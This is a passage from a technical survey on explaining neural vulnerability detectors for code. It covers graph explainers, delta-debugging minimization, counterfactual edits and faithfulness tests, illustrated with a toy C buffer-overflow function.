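GNNExplainer is the standard explainer for these networks. It looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, state the goal as maximizing the mutual information between the prediction Y and the subgraph G_S:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the detector doesn't change, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. The six edges of `save_name` allow only 64 subgraphs, but a function with 50 edges has more than 10¹⁵. GNNExplainer therefore learns a number for each edge by gradient descent, minimizing

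−log P(Y = ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + λ₁ Σ σ(Mᵢⱼ) + λ₂ Σ H(σ(Mᵢⱼ))

A is the table of edges, X holds the node vectors, and ŷ is the original prediction. σ maps each entry of the mask M to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each edge by its mask value. The first term rewards keeping the prediction, the second penalizes keeping many edges, and the third pushes the mask values toward 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then drops the edges with low mask values, and the statements joined by the remaining edges are the explanation.

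Suppose the detector gives `save_name` a probability of 0.93 with the full graph, 0.91 with only the edges 2 → 3 and 3 → 4, and 0.20 with no edges. If λ₁ is 0.05 and every mask entry is exactly 0 or 1, the loss is 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 for the full graph, 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 for the two edges, and 1.61 for the empty graph. The two edges have the lowest loss of these three, and they highlight lines 2, 3 and 4.

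*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that, in at least one simple case, the best subgraph for this search consists of exactly the edges with a positive gradient times input. In larger networks, gradient descent can settle on different masks depending on where it starts. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, found that restarts on the same graph often ranked the edges quite differently, and a separate trial with up to 1,600 steps didn't stabilize the rankings. Their graphs were molecules, online discussions and synthetic patterns, so the rankings may be more stable for code, but a developer who runs the search twice might see different subgraphs highlighted.

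Ying and colleagues note that the subgraph can also be disconnected when the network classifies a whole graph, as a vulnerability detector does. They suggest keeping the largest connected piece where an explanation ought to be connected. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025), an extraction method that took connectivity into account did better than the alternative with every explainer tested.

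PGExplainer has a similar objective but trains a separate network to predict the masks. After training, this network can explain new functions without a new search for each one. According to *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), PGExplainer explains only the graph's structure, not the node features, and assumes that edges are selected independently. It also needs training data, and its masks may be poor for functions unlike those it trained on.

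GNN-LRP extends relevance propagation to graphs and scores walks, which are sequences of edges that information can travel along. In `save_name`, the walk 1 → 3 → 4 follows the user's input into the array and then into the user record. Because a walk keeps these steps in order, unlike a set of separate edges, it seems well suited to bugs in which unsafe input reaches a dangerous operation.

### IVDetect's highlighted statements

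IVDetect was the first prominent vulnerability detector to use GNNExplainer. Li, Wang and Nguyen (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations*, built it on program dependence graphs and compared GNNExplainer with attention weights and plain gradients. They trained the detector on other datasets and tested the explanations on BigVul:

| Statements shown | Attention | Gradients | GNNExplainer |
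|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The scores are accuracies, but under a lenient definition. An explanation counts as correct if it contains at least one statement that the fix deleted or changed. If the fix added a statement, it is enough for the explanation to contain something that shares a dependence with the new code. Suppose a programmer repairs `save_name` by inserting this check before line 3:

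```c
if (strlen(name) >= sizeof buf) return;
```

The check uses `name` from line 1 and decides whether lines 3 and 4 run. Lines 1, 3 and 4 would all count as correct, so an explanation that highlighted only the harmless `memcpy` would succeed.

Even by this standard, a single highlighted statement was right only 5% of the time. A random pick would probably do about as well, since 7% of the lines in the median vulnerable BigVul function have labels.

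Li and colleagues evaluated explanations only for vulnerable functions that the detector had correctly flagged. In their separate detection test on BigVul, IVDetect's precision was 23%, so a developer would also see highlighted statements for more than three false alerts for every correct one. Li and colleagues also write that they used the fixed statements as labels to train the interpretation model, although GNNExplainer doesn't need labels of this kind. If the labels did influence the highlights, part of the 0.67 comes from training the model to locate fixed statements rather than from explaining the detector's predictions.

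GNNExplainer's lead over gradients may not hold against better gradient methods. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested explainers on networks that classify individual nodes. Integrated gradients scored 0.87 for the pertinence of its edges, against 0.54 for GNNExplainer. That test didn't involve code, but it is a reason to doubt that IVDetect's comparison settles which method is best.

An explanation can overlap with the fix and still leave out part of the bug, as one of Li and colleagues' examples shows. A Linux driver reads a message's size from a user's memory, allocates a buffer for the message, and then reads the whole message again, including its size. Another thread can change the size between the two reads, and the bug is the resulting mismatch. The explanation they list includes the second read but not the first, yet it counts as correct because it contains a line that the fix changed.

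### Keeping the alert or clearing it

GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph that is sufficient, meaning that the detector still raises the alert when it sees only that part. A necessary subgraph, in the sense used here, is one whose removal clears the alert. The toy AND and OR detectors from the previous section show how far apart these can be:

| | AND detector | OR detector |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest part that keeps the alert | Both fragments | Either fragment |
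| Smallest part whose removal clears it | Either fragment | Both fragments |

If the OR detector flags two unchecked copies, a minimal sufficient explanation highlights only one, and fixing that one won't remove the alert. With the AND detector, a minimal necessary explanation may highlight the array but not the copy that overflows it.

Li and colleagues confuse sufficiency with necessity. They search for a sufficient subgraph but conclude that the detector would not have flagged the function without it. The OR detector is a counterexample.

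CFExplainer searches for a necessary subgraph instead. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, define the explanation as the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction from vulnerable to benign. Their method also learns a mask, but with a different loss:

L = α · P(ŷ | Ã, X) + (1 − α) · BCE(Ã, A)

Here Ã is the masked table of edges. The first term is the probability of the original prediction, which CFExplainer is designed to lower. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which grows as Ã departs from the original table, and α sets the balance between the two terms. CFExplainer then removes the edges with the lowest mask values, eight by default. It can also test every combination of those edges to find smaller or alternative changes that remove the alert. Gradient descent on the mask requires gradients through the detector, not just its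 outputs, although Chu and colleagues describe their setting as black-box.

A vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, illustrates the idea. The code reads a chunk size from a server's response without rejecting negative numbers, then uses it to calculate how much to write into a buffer. A sufficient subgraph includes the buffer writes but leaves out the statement that reads the chunk size. The minimal change removes a single edge, from that statement to the calculation, which points the developer to the source of the bad value.

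On BigVul, the advantage was smaller than this example suggests. Chu and colleagues tested four kinds of graph network and counted an explanation as correct if it contained at least one statement that the fix deleted or modified. On GIN, CFExplainer was correct for 60% of functions and GNNExplainer for 53%. On the other three networks, the two methods differed by at most about two percentage points. CFExplainer's precision was only 13% to 14%, so the fix had changed about one in seven of the statements it highlighted. CFExplainer beat all six other explainers at finding edges whose removal changes the prediction, but its loss trains it to do this.

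Coca combines both conditions and also changes the detector. Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Coca*, argue that an explainer can't give good reasons for a detector that changes its verdict when someone renames a variable. They start by rewriting the training functions in six ways that preserve their meaning:

- renaming functions or variables
- swapping the two sides of a logical operation
- reordering independent statements
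- exchanging `for` and `while` loops
- swapping the branches of an `if` and negating its condition
- replacing `switch` with `if`

The training then pulls together the vectors of equivalent versions, and those of functions with the same label. This raised the F-measures of three graph detectors from 27–35% to 32–38%. The training should make the detectors less sensitive to names and layout, but none of the six edits removes a `memcpy`, so a detector could still use that call as a spurious cue.

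The explainer then minimizes

‖M‖₁ + ‖F‖₁ + α · L_f + (1 − α) · L_c

M and F are masks over edges and node features, and the first two terms keep them small. L_f is zero when the selected part alone gives an alert probability of at least 0.75. L_c is zero when removing that part lowers the probability to 0.25 or less. For both toy detectors, only the pair of fragments meets both conditions, so Coca would avoid the incomplete highlights described above.

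Cao and colleagues tested the explanations on D2A, a dataset that marks the statements involved in triggering each vulnerability. These are the results for ReVeal, the graph detector that did best after the new training:

| Explainer | Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Sufficient | 23% | 47% |
| PGExplainer | Sufficient | 27% | 51% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Necessary | 39% | 35% |
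| Coca | Both | 50% | 58% |

The sufficient explanations contained more of the marked statements but also more irrelevant ones. Much of Coca's precision came from its better-trained detector. With the same explainer but the original version of ReVeal, precision was 36% and recall was 53%.

The researchers also asked three students and two security experts to rate explanations for 50 functions. They agreed at least somewhat in 86% of cases that the explanation gave enough information, and in 94% that it was concise enough. But the participants also saw the dataset's description of each vulnerability and its marked statements, and each function had only one rater. The ratings therefore measure plausibility and don't show whether Coca would help anyone judge an unfamiliar alert.

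### Does a deleted edge correspond to a program?

A developer can't delete a dependence directly, because it follows from what the statements do. The edge 2 → 3 exists because line 3 writes to the array that line 2 declares. A graph that has both statements but no edge between them doesn't correspond to any possible program. During the search, a mask entry might also be a fraction such as 0.4, which has no meaning in C.

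The edge 3 → 4 is different because a developer can remove it, and leave the rest of the dependence graph unchanged, by swapping lines 3 and 4 so that `memcpy` runs before `strcpy`. The new program stores an empty name and still overflows. If the detector calls this graph benign, CFExplainer can correctly report that the alert depended on the edge, but a developer who treats the report as a suggested fix will break the function and leave the vulnerability in place.

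Real repairs of `save_name` are quite different. Replacing `strcpy` with a copy that respects the array's size changes the content of node 3 and leaves all six edges in place. A length check adds a node and new edges. In the FFmpeg case, too, a check for negative numbers would still let valid chunk sizes reach the calculation. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes come from graph theory and don't account for the particular features of vulnerabilities.

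A mask of this kind can't add a missing check, because it multiplies existing edges and a missing edge stays at zero. De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, address this with XPlore, which can also add edges and change node features. They show that some predictions change only with such additions. But XPlore uses no domain knowledge, and they warn that it may propose chemically impossible molecules. On code, it could presumably add a dependence that no order of statements would produce. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found no consistently best explainer when several types of edit were available.

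Deleting an edge can mean two different operations. Suppose line 4 averages the information from lines 1, 2 and 3, each with a weight of 1/3. If an explainer removes the edge from line 3 and recomputes the average, the other two weights rise to 1/2. If it only blocks the message from line 3, they stay at 1/3. Di Mauro and colleagues compared these operations in 11 combinations of dataset and network where they can differ. In nine, each ranking of edges scored better under the operation used to build it, so an explainer's test results can depend on which operation the tester chose.

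Editing the source code and rebuilding the graph avoids impossible programs if the edited code is valid. *VISION* (2025) trains a graph detector on pairs of functions with opposite labels, created by editing source code with a language model's help. *ObliVul* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) edits the graph directly but bases the edits on the program's meaning. A rule-based analyser produces warnings, and a language model proposes the protections that each warning depends on, such as a bounds check. ObliVul matches these protections to the graph, then checks whether the estimated risk falls when it adds missing ones and rises when it removes existing ones.

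For `save_name`, that would mean testing the effect of a length check, which a developer could write. Tan and colleagues caution that the method doesn't strictly prove how the complete program behaves. They used ObliVul to rank warnings for the Linux kernel, and manual review then identified four real vulnerabilities. Three of their patches are now part of the official code. This is good evidence that the ranking helped reviewers find bugs, but it doesn't show how much the graph edits contributed.

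## What can be learned by deleting or rewriting the code?

A tester can delete or rewrite part of a function, run the detector again and note whether the alert remains. Like LIME, this method needs only the detector's outputs. The tester deletes code to find a small part of the function that is enough to keep the alert, and rewrites code to find a small change that clears it. A compiler can check whether the edited text is a valid program, whereas deleting an edge from a graph may not match any change a programmer could make.

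### Deleting as much as the alert allows

Most deletion studies use delta debugging, which comes from ordinary software testing. Developers of the Mozilla browser were receiving crash reports with long web pages attached, and they wanted the few pieces that caused each crash. Delta debugging finds them by repeated cutting:

1. Split the input into n parts, starting with two.
2. Test each part alone. If one still causes the crash, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
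3. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and test the rest. If the crash remains, leave that part out and continue with n − 1 parts.
4. If nothing works, double n. Stop when the parts can't get any smaller.

Suppose an input has eight tokens, and the crash needs the third and the eighth. No half or quarter of the input causes the crash on its own. The crash remains after the search removes tokens 1 and 2, and then 5 and 6. The search then removes tokens 4 and 7 one at a time and stops with 3 and 8. These two tokens are 1-minimal, meaning that removing either one would stop the crash.

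Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, shortened programs while preserving a detector's alert instead of a crash. Their method starts from a vulnerable function that the detector has correctly flagged. It accepts a deletion only if the shortened program compiles, the detector still flags it, and it contains either the original fault or no fault. The last condition stops the search from introducing new bugs. Infer, a program analyser that doesn't use machine learning, does most of the checking for faults.

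Take the detector that flags `save_name` because of its `memcpy`. The search could delete the whole of line 3 and then the unused parameter:

```c
void save_name(struct user *u) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
    memcpy(u->name, buf, sizeof buf);
}
```

This program compiles and no longer has the overflow, but the detector still flags it, so the overflow wasn't necessary for the alert. The search should not also delete `= {0}`, because line 4 would then copy uninitialized memory, which is a new bug.

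Suneja and colleagues give an example of each outcome. In the first, a function writes one element past the end of a ten-element array. None of the function's halves or quarters compiled, and the first successful deletion, on the 13th attempt, removed an irrelevant statement, `a + 3;`. The version from attempt 46 was 1-minimal and still had the overflow. In the second, a loop copies 11 characters into an array with room for ten. A convolutional network flagged that function and still flagged it after the search had deleted the copying statement.

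### How often does the fault survive?

To turn such cases into a score, Suneja and colleagues divide the true positives (TP), the vulnerable functions that a detector flags, into two groups. TP′ counts those whose shortened version still has the fault, and FN′ counts those whose shortened version has lost it. With FN for the vulnerable functions that the detector missed from the start, signal-aware recall is

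SAR = TP′ / (TP′ + FN′ + FN)

Ordinary recall is TP / (TP + FN), and TP = TP′ + FN′, so signal-aware recall can never exceed it. A detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall but signal-aware recall close to zero, because the search could delete nearly the whole function.

They trained three kinds of network on three datasets. The s-bAbI dataset consists of generated C programs that may contain buffer overflows. Juliet is a suite of artificial test cases for program analysers. The GitHub data are 6,728 functions from real projects, taken from D2A. Each cell gives recall followed by signal-aware recall, in percent:

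| Dataset | Convolutional | Recurrent | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
| GitHub | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

The graph network flagged 997 of every 1,000 vulnerable functions in s-bAbI. It still flagged 370 of these after the overflow was gone.

The fall on real code is smaller, from 69.8 to 60.8, but this doesn't make those detectors more trustworthy. Their accuracy was only 57% to 60%. About 13% of the correctly flagged GitHub functions could not be shortened, and for the convolutional network this was always because they failed to compile. A function that can't be shortened keeps its fault, so these cases presumably counted in the detectors' favour.

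On the synthetic datasets, the three networks largely agreed on which functions kept their fault, with overlaps of 91% and 97%. Suneja and colleagues suspect that all three had learned the same quirks of the data. The programs themselves could also explain the agreement. Because the code must still compile, the fault may remain in the same functions whichever network is used.

### What the shortened program leaves open

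A 1-minimal program isn't necessarily the smallest one that keeps the alert. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten instructions for language-model agents, assumes the test is monotone, meaning that adding material to a passing input never makes it fail. Under that assumption, no smaller part of a 1-minimal result can pass. Detectors violate this assumption. When Suneja and colleagues added the harmless statement `a = 43;` after an overflow, a graph network with an F-measure of 99% changed its prediction from buggy to non-buggy. So deleting two tokens together may keep an alert that deleting either one alone would clear, and finding the smallest program that keeps the alert would take an exponential number of tests.

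Suneja and colleagues conclude that their score is an upper bound, because the search may stop at a program that has the fault even though a smaller one without it exists. The score is an upper bound on how often the detector needs the fault, but not on how often the fault alone would be enough to raise the alert. With an OR detector that reacts to either an unchecked `strcpy` or a `memcpy`, the search might keep only the `memcpy` in `save_name`. The case would then count against the detector, although the unchecked `strcpy` alone would also have raised the alert.

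The choice of checker makes a much larger difference. In a follow-up, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) again trained a graph network on Juliet, with a recall of 99.9%. Its signal-aware recall was 12.8% when Infer alone decided whether the fault was still there, and 48.4% when they also accepted programs that still had the faulty line. The 2020 study used the second rule on a larger selection of Juliet functions and found 76.8%. An example from the 2021 paper shows why the second rule is lenient. The search deleted the word `memcpy` from a faulty call and left its arguments in parentheses. The result is valid C that copies nothing, but the detector still gets credit because part of the faulty line remains.

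Shortened code may also be unlike anything in the training data. The compiler rejects invalid code, but what remains of the Juliet copying loop includes an endless `for (;;)` and a line containing only `(data);`. Few programmers would write either. The network may have flagged the original program because of the overflow and the shortened one because it was strange. *SEDCoT* (2026), a study of translating COBOL programs, describes the same weakness in ordinary delta debugging. If the inputs "abc" and "ab" both crash a program, but for different reasons, delta debugging that checks only for a crash will shorten "abc" to "ab" and lose the original cause.

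The detectors did raise false alarms on many harmless programs that compile. This is evidence against relying on them, but it doesn't show what each original alert was based on.

The results of the follow-up's attempted fix are ambiguous in the same way. Suneja and colleagues added shortened programs to the training data, each labelled according to whether it still had the fault. On Juliet, this raised signal-aware recall under the strict checker from 12.8% to 61.8%, while recall stayed at 99.8%. Adding ordinary examples instead didn't help. The network may have learned to look for the fault, but some of the gain may come from training on the kind of program that the test uses. Presenting the original training programs in order of complexity, without any shortened ones, improved the ratio of signal-aware recall to recall by up to 32% on s-bAbI but not at all on Juliet. On the real functions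 from D2A, adding shortened programs improved the ratio by only 13%.

### Predictions from a few fragments

Other researchers dropped the requirement that the code stay valid. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, studied models that predict a method's name from its body and models that find a wrongly used variable. One model correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. The search reduced the method to

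`d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`

and the model still gave the right name, with a probability of 0.79. Everything that identified the code as an Android program had gone, apart from a call to another method with the same name.

For method names, the search removed an average of 61% to 62% of the tokens it was allowed to remove, compared with 89% to 94% for misused variables. The code shrank about as much for wrong predictions (65%) as for correct ones (63%), so a short remaining snippet isn't a sign that the prediction is right.

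Deleting code can also produce more than one explanation for the same prediction. For a method called `main`, deleting whole units of syntax left an empty method with a parameter named `args`, while deleting single characters left a call to `Main`. The model made the same prediction in both cases, so either clue was apparently enough. A developer who saw only one result would have no reason to suspect the other.

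Rabin and colleagues don't regard these shortcuts as illegitimate. In one function, the variable `mtime` was used where `name` belonged. A recurrent network made the same prediction after almost everything but the call that received the wrong variable was deleted, and a transformer did so after almost everything but a later assignment to `mtime` was deleted. Both lines are sensible clues to this bug, but it is worrying that the predictions depended on so little of the function.

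*WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It separated the features that determine a prediction from the rest of the program, and found that four code models, including CodeBERT, relied on simple syntax or even just identifier names.

Later work has mostly made the search faster. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) used Perses, a tool that follows the programming language's grammar and can remove a whole branch of the syntax tree at once. Perses removed 20% more tokens than delta debugging and took about 8 minutes on large programs instead of 17. *AutoDiDact* (2026) describes newer tools in which a language model proposes simplifications, which requires extra model calls for every input. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies delta debugging to the worked examples in a language model's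 prompt. Faster searches make it practical to test larger models, but the doubts about what a shortened program shows remain.

### Rewriting the code to clear the alert

A counterfactual explanation replaces code instead of deleting it, so the result can still look like something a programmer would write. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) developed the method at Facebook for three models that make predictions about code changes. One predicts whether a change will slow the software down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether the change could let untrusted data spread.

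They began by interviewing three engineers who were experts in these tasks, and discussed about ten predictions with each. Four requirements came out of the interviews:

- **Plausibility:** the new code should look like real code.
- **Actionability:** the explanation should point to something the developer can change. Cito and colleagues considered editing only the newly added lines, but decided against it because the models also use deleted and unchanged lines.
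- **Consistency:** a replacement should apply to every occurrence of an identifier.
- **Proximity:** several edits in one explanation should be close together.

Their formal definition has three conditions. Let P be the program, π(P) the edited version, M the model's prediction, G the true label, and D the distribution that the training data come from. The edit π is a counterfactual explanation if

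1. M(P) ≠ M(π(P)), so the prediction changes,
2. G(P) ≠ G(π(P)), so the true label changes too, and
3. π(P) ~ D, so the edited program is natural.

An adversarial example meets the first condition but not the second. It is an edit that makes the model's prediction wrong without changing the right answer, and it doesn't have to look natural. If renaming `buf` to `tmp` cleared the alert on `save_name`, the rename would be an adversarial example, because the overflow would still be there. Changing `strcpy` to `strcmp` removes the overflow, because `strcmp` only compares two strings. If that change cleared the alert, it would be a counterfactual explanation and would direct the developer to the copy. It would still be a bad repair, because the function would no longer save the name.

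To find natural replacements, Cito and colleagues use a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden tokens, as CodeBERT was. The search works as follows:

1. Hide one token and let the masked model propose replacements that fit the surrounding code.
2. Insert each proposal and run the detector.
3. If the prediction changes, record the replacement as an explanation.
4. If it doesn't, keep the token as a candidate. Take the most promising candidate, hide another token along with it, and repeat.

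In their running example, a programmer replaces a call to the optimized function `genStoreHandle` with the generic `genHandle`, and the model predicts a slowdown. When the search hides `genHandle` and the masked model fills the gap with `genSimple`, the prediction changes, so the developer can concentrate on that call. In a variant of the example, the prediction changes only if `probe` also replaces `store` a few lines below. Cito and colleagues suspect that delta debugging would miss causes in separate places, but delta debugging's third step can find them, as it did with tokens 3 and 8 above.

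The search took from 30 seconds to 10 minutes per code change, so it was run in advance and the results were attached to the code review. The search only replaces tokens with other tokens, so it can't insert a missing length check.

### The condition that the search can't check

The search tests the first condition by running the detector, and the masked model makes the third likely. The search does not test the second, because determining whether an edit changes the true label would require a reliable way to tell vulnerable code from safe code, which would make the detector unnecessary.

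For `save_name`, the masked model might replace the 16 on line 2 with 256. The new code looks natural, and a detector that has learned to flag small arrays might clear the alert. But line 4 would now write 256 bytes into a 16-byte field every time the function runs.

One of the paper's examples appears to break the second condition. The model for untrusted data flags a change, and the alert disappears when `$count` replaces `$content`. The consistency rule requires replacing every occurrence, so the replacement only renames a variable and does not change how the data flows. By the paper's definition, this is closer to an adversarial example. It still shows that the model depends on a name, but a developer would learn nothing from it about where untrusted data might go.

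Cito and colleagues answer that an accurate model's predictions nearly always match the true labels, so an edit that changes one will usually change the other. But a search for changed predictions will find many that are the detector's mistakes. Suppose a search tries 1,000 natural rewrites of a function that really is vulnerable. Of these, 990 leave the fault in place and 10 remove it, and the detector is right about 98% of each group. The detector will wrongly clear about 20 of the 990 and correctly clear nearly all of the 10, so about two-thirds of the counterfactuals will leave the fault in place.

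Vulnerability detectors are often far less accurate than that. In *Characterizing Counterfactual Explanation Search Spaces*, Lutnik (2024) found that the models available for the thesis reached at most 68.78% accuracy at separating vulnerable from safe C++ code. Of the search methods Lutnik compared, a greedy search found its first counterfactual fastest, while a search guided by integrated gradients found none in 90% of its runs. Apparently, replacing the tokens with high attribution scores would not always clear the alert.

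*VISION* builds the second condition into its data by using pairs with opposite labels, and one of its measures is accuracy on pairs. However, the labels are only as reliable as the edits that produced them.

### Thirty predictions, three engineers

Cito and colleagues then asked three engineers and research scientists at Facebook to think aloud while judging 30 randomly chosen predictions, with up to five counterfactuals for each. The participants found the explanations useful in 25 cases, including nine in which they found them very useful. They correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases (85% of the slowdown predictions and 90% of the screenshot predictions).

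Nobody judged the predictions without explanations. The engineers could read the code, so they might have been right 26 times out of 30 without them. The paper doesn't report how many of the 30 predictions were correct. If 26 were, someone who trusted the model every time would have scored the same. Even if the 30 judgments were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%, and they aren't independent, because only three people made them.

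The study therefore shows that these engineers liked counterfactuals, but it can't show that counterfactuals improved anyone's decisions. When a prediction was correct, the explanation tended to support a suspicion the engineer already had. One participant warned that this could be confirmation bias.

Separately, Cito and colleagues compared their explanations with reasons that experts had written for the untrusted-data task. They drew 30 code changes at random and kept the 11 for which their search had found a counterfactual of at most five tokens. Two of the researchers matched the experts' reasons to tokens in the code. In 10 of the 11 cases, at least one of the top five explanations overlapped with the expert's reason by half or more.

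That is good agreement, but it applies only to changes where the search succeeded. Across the original sample of 30 changes, a developer would have received a matching explanation for 10. The search also found as many as 124 counterfactuals for a single change, and a developer shown five of them would still have to work out which one to believe.

An older method, which deletes tokens until the prediction flips, won or tied on only two of the same 11 changes, while the new method did so on ten. To win, a method had to agree with the expert and then give the shorter explanation. The older method found nothing in four cases. But the 11 changes were chosen because the new method had succeeded on them, which gave it an advantage.

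### Does a nonsensical explanation mean a wrong prediction?

Cito and colleagues also report a strong correlation between nonsensical counterfactuals and wrong predictions, which would be very useful if it held. Suppose the model predicts a slowdown, and the only edit that reverses the prediction replaces a call that draws part of the screen. They argue that a developer who can see that this call has nothing to do with speed should conclude that the prediction was wrong.

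The conclusion doesn't follow, because if two programs have the same true label and the model gives them different predictions, it is wrong about exactly one of them, and that may be the edited one. In the calculation above, the original alert was correct, but two-thirds of the counterfactuals left the fault in place.

Such a counterfactual is still evidence of a false alarm, though weak. A function without a fault has none to remove, so almost every edit that clears a false alarm leaves the true label unchanged. With the numbers above, the label stays the same for about 100% of edits that clear false alarms and 67% of edits that clear correct alerts. If half of all alerts are correct, one nonsensical counterfactual raises the chance of a false alarm from 50% to about 60%. A less accurate detector would produce more nonsensical counterfactuals for correct alerts, making the evidence even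 weaker.

The participants treated unreasonable edits as their strongest reason to distrust a prediction. But some edits were unreasonable because the masked model made a mistake, such as calling a method that the class doesn't have, and these are weak evidence about the prediction. The paper gives no figures for the correlation between nonsensical counterfactuals and incorrect predictions. Counting the nonsensical counterfactuals separately for correct and incorrect predictions would have tested it, and the 30 judged cases could have provided a small first sample.

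## Do the highlighted lines show what the model relied on?

Researchers can't check an explanation by reading the neural network, as a developer can check an alert by reading the code, so they test its faithfulness indirectly. The standard tests are fidelity, which alters the code and measures the effect on the prediction; weight randomization, which alters the model and checks whether the highlight changes; stability, which alters the code and checks whether the highlight changes; and agreement, which compares the highlights from different explainers. Each test can expose a bad explainer, but passing any one of them doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

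### Removing or keeping the highlighted code

Fidelity measures how much the prediction depends on the highlighted part. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, use two versions for graph detectors:

fidelity+ = average of f(x) − f(x without the highlighted part)

fidelity− = average of 1 − [f(x) − f(highlighted part alone)]

Here f is the probability that the code is vulnerable, and the average is over the test functions. Higher is better for both scores. Fidelity+ is high when the highlighted part is necessary for the alert, and fidelity− is high when that part alone is enough to keep it.

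The detector flags `save_name` with a probability of 0.93 because of the `memcpy` on line 4. Suppose the probability falls to 0.13 when line 4 is removed and is 0.90 when only line 4 is kept. A highlight on line 4 then has a fidelity+ of 0.80 and a fidelity− of 0.97. Both scores should be excellent because the detector did rely on line 4, even though that line is harmless.

Chu and colleagues use a yes-or-no version of fidelity+, the share of explanations whose removal changes the prediction. They added it because comparing explanations with labelled lines doesn't measure how much the explanations influence the detector.

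A high fidelity− can be weak evidence that the model relied on the highlighted lines. A detector that returned 0.93 for any input would give every highlight a perfect score of 1. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real code, where randomly chosen statements had high fidelity− but low fidelity+. The graph detectors' predictions hardly changed, whichever statements remained.

Fidelity+ has the opposite weakness. With the OR detector, highlighting one of the two unchecked copies scores 0, even though the detector responded to that copy. Fidelity+ also favours explainers that search for large changes in the prediction, since they optimize nearly the same quantity it measures.

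### Code unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to removal tests, which also applied to the shortened programs, is that they give the model strange inputs. To remove a statement from a graph, Cheng and colleagues set its vector to zero, but no statement in the training data has a zero vector. When the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.13, the detector may have relied on the `memcpy`, or it may give low probabilities to damaged graphs.

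Removing other statements for comparison helps. If the probability stays high without line 3, the damage from removing a statement doesn't by itself explain the fall. But some removals damage the code more than others. Removing the declaration of `buf` on line 2 leaves two later lines referring to an array that doesn't exist, while removing line 4 leaves ordinary code.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* replies to this objection with two conditions for a faithful attribution:

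- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each alteration to within a tolerance ξ. If Δ is the observed change in the model's output and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity:** the alterations belong to a family that the model was trained to handle.

Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only for a stated set of alterations, as the toy AND detector shows. Single deletion gives each fragment a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either one. Adding the scores predicts a fall of 2 when both are removed, but the output can only fall from 1 to 0. Shapley values of 0.5 each correctly predict the effect of removing both but are wrong by 0.5 for removing either one alone. No pair of scores can be right in all three cases if the scores are simply added.

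The paper's model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition because of how it was trained. In each training text, a special mask token replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them, so masked tokens are familiar inputs. According to the paper, earlier work used the same idea in fine-tuning. A developer of a vulnerability detector could therefore mask random tokens during fine-tuning and then use masks in the fidelity test.

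This answers the objection well, but masking code differs slightly from deleting it. If a mask covers only `strcpy` on line 3, the remaining `(buf, name);` still suggests a copying function. A model trained to fill gaps may infer the missing name and keep the alert, and the test would then understate how much the alert depended on `strcpy`.

Realistic edits are another way to keep inputs familiar. If a detector was trained on functions from before and after their fixes, replacing line 3 with a bounded copy should produce code similar to its training data. Shuvo (2026), in *Detecting Interprocedural Software Vulnerabilities Using Causal Deep Learning*, tests a detector by strengthening a safety check, disconnecting a function call or neutralizing the dangerous operation. The score is (p − p′)², where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the edit. Squaring hides the direction of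 the change, so a separate score records whether the probability changed in the expected direction. Shuvo uses "causal faithfulness" for explanations that follow the program's control flow and data flow. An explanation could be faithful to the code in this sense without describing what the detector relied on.

### Random weights, harmless edits and second opinions

The randomization test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and runs the explainer again. A random network has learned nothing about vulnerabilities, so if the highlights stay much the same, they can't have depended on what the trained model had learned.

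This would be a revealing test for LineVul. A random network might well spread its attention fairly evenly, so LineVul would rank lines mostly by length. If that ranking resembled LineVul's usual one, much of its success at finding labelled lines would be due to line length. But passing the test proves little. An explainer that picked lines at random would pass, because its highlights change every time.

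Stability tests check whether an explanation stays the same when nothing that should affect it has changed. The simplest test runs the explainer repeatedly on the same input. *DeepAID* (2021), a study of explainers for security systems that detect anomalies, did this and measured how similar the explanations were. Explainers based on random sampling did poorly, while those that pass scores backward through the network were very stable. An unstable explainer must be wrong on some runs, but a stable one isn't necessarily right, since an explainer that always highlighted the first line would be perfectly stable.

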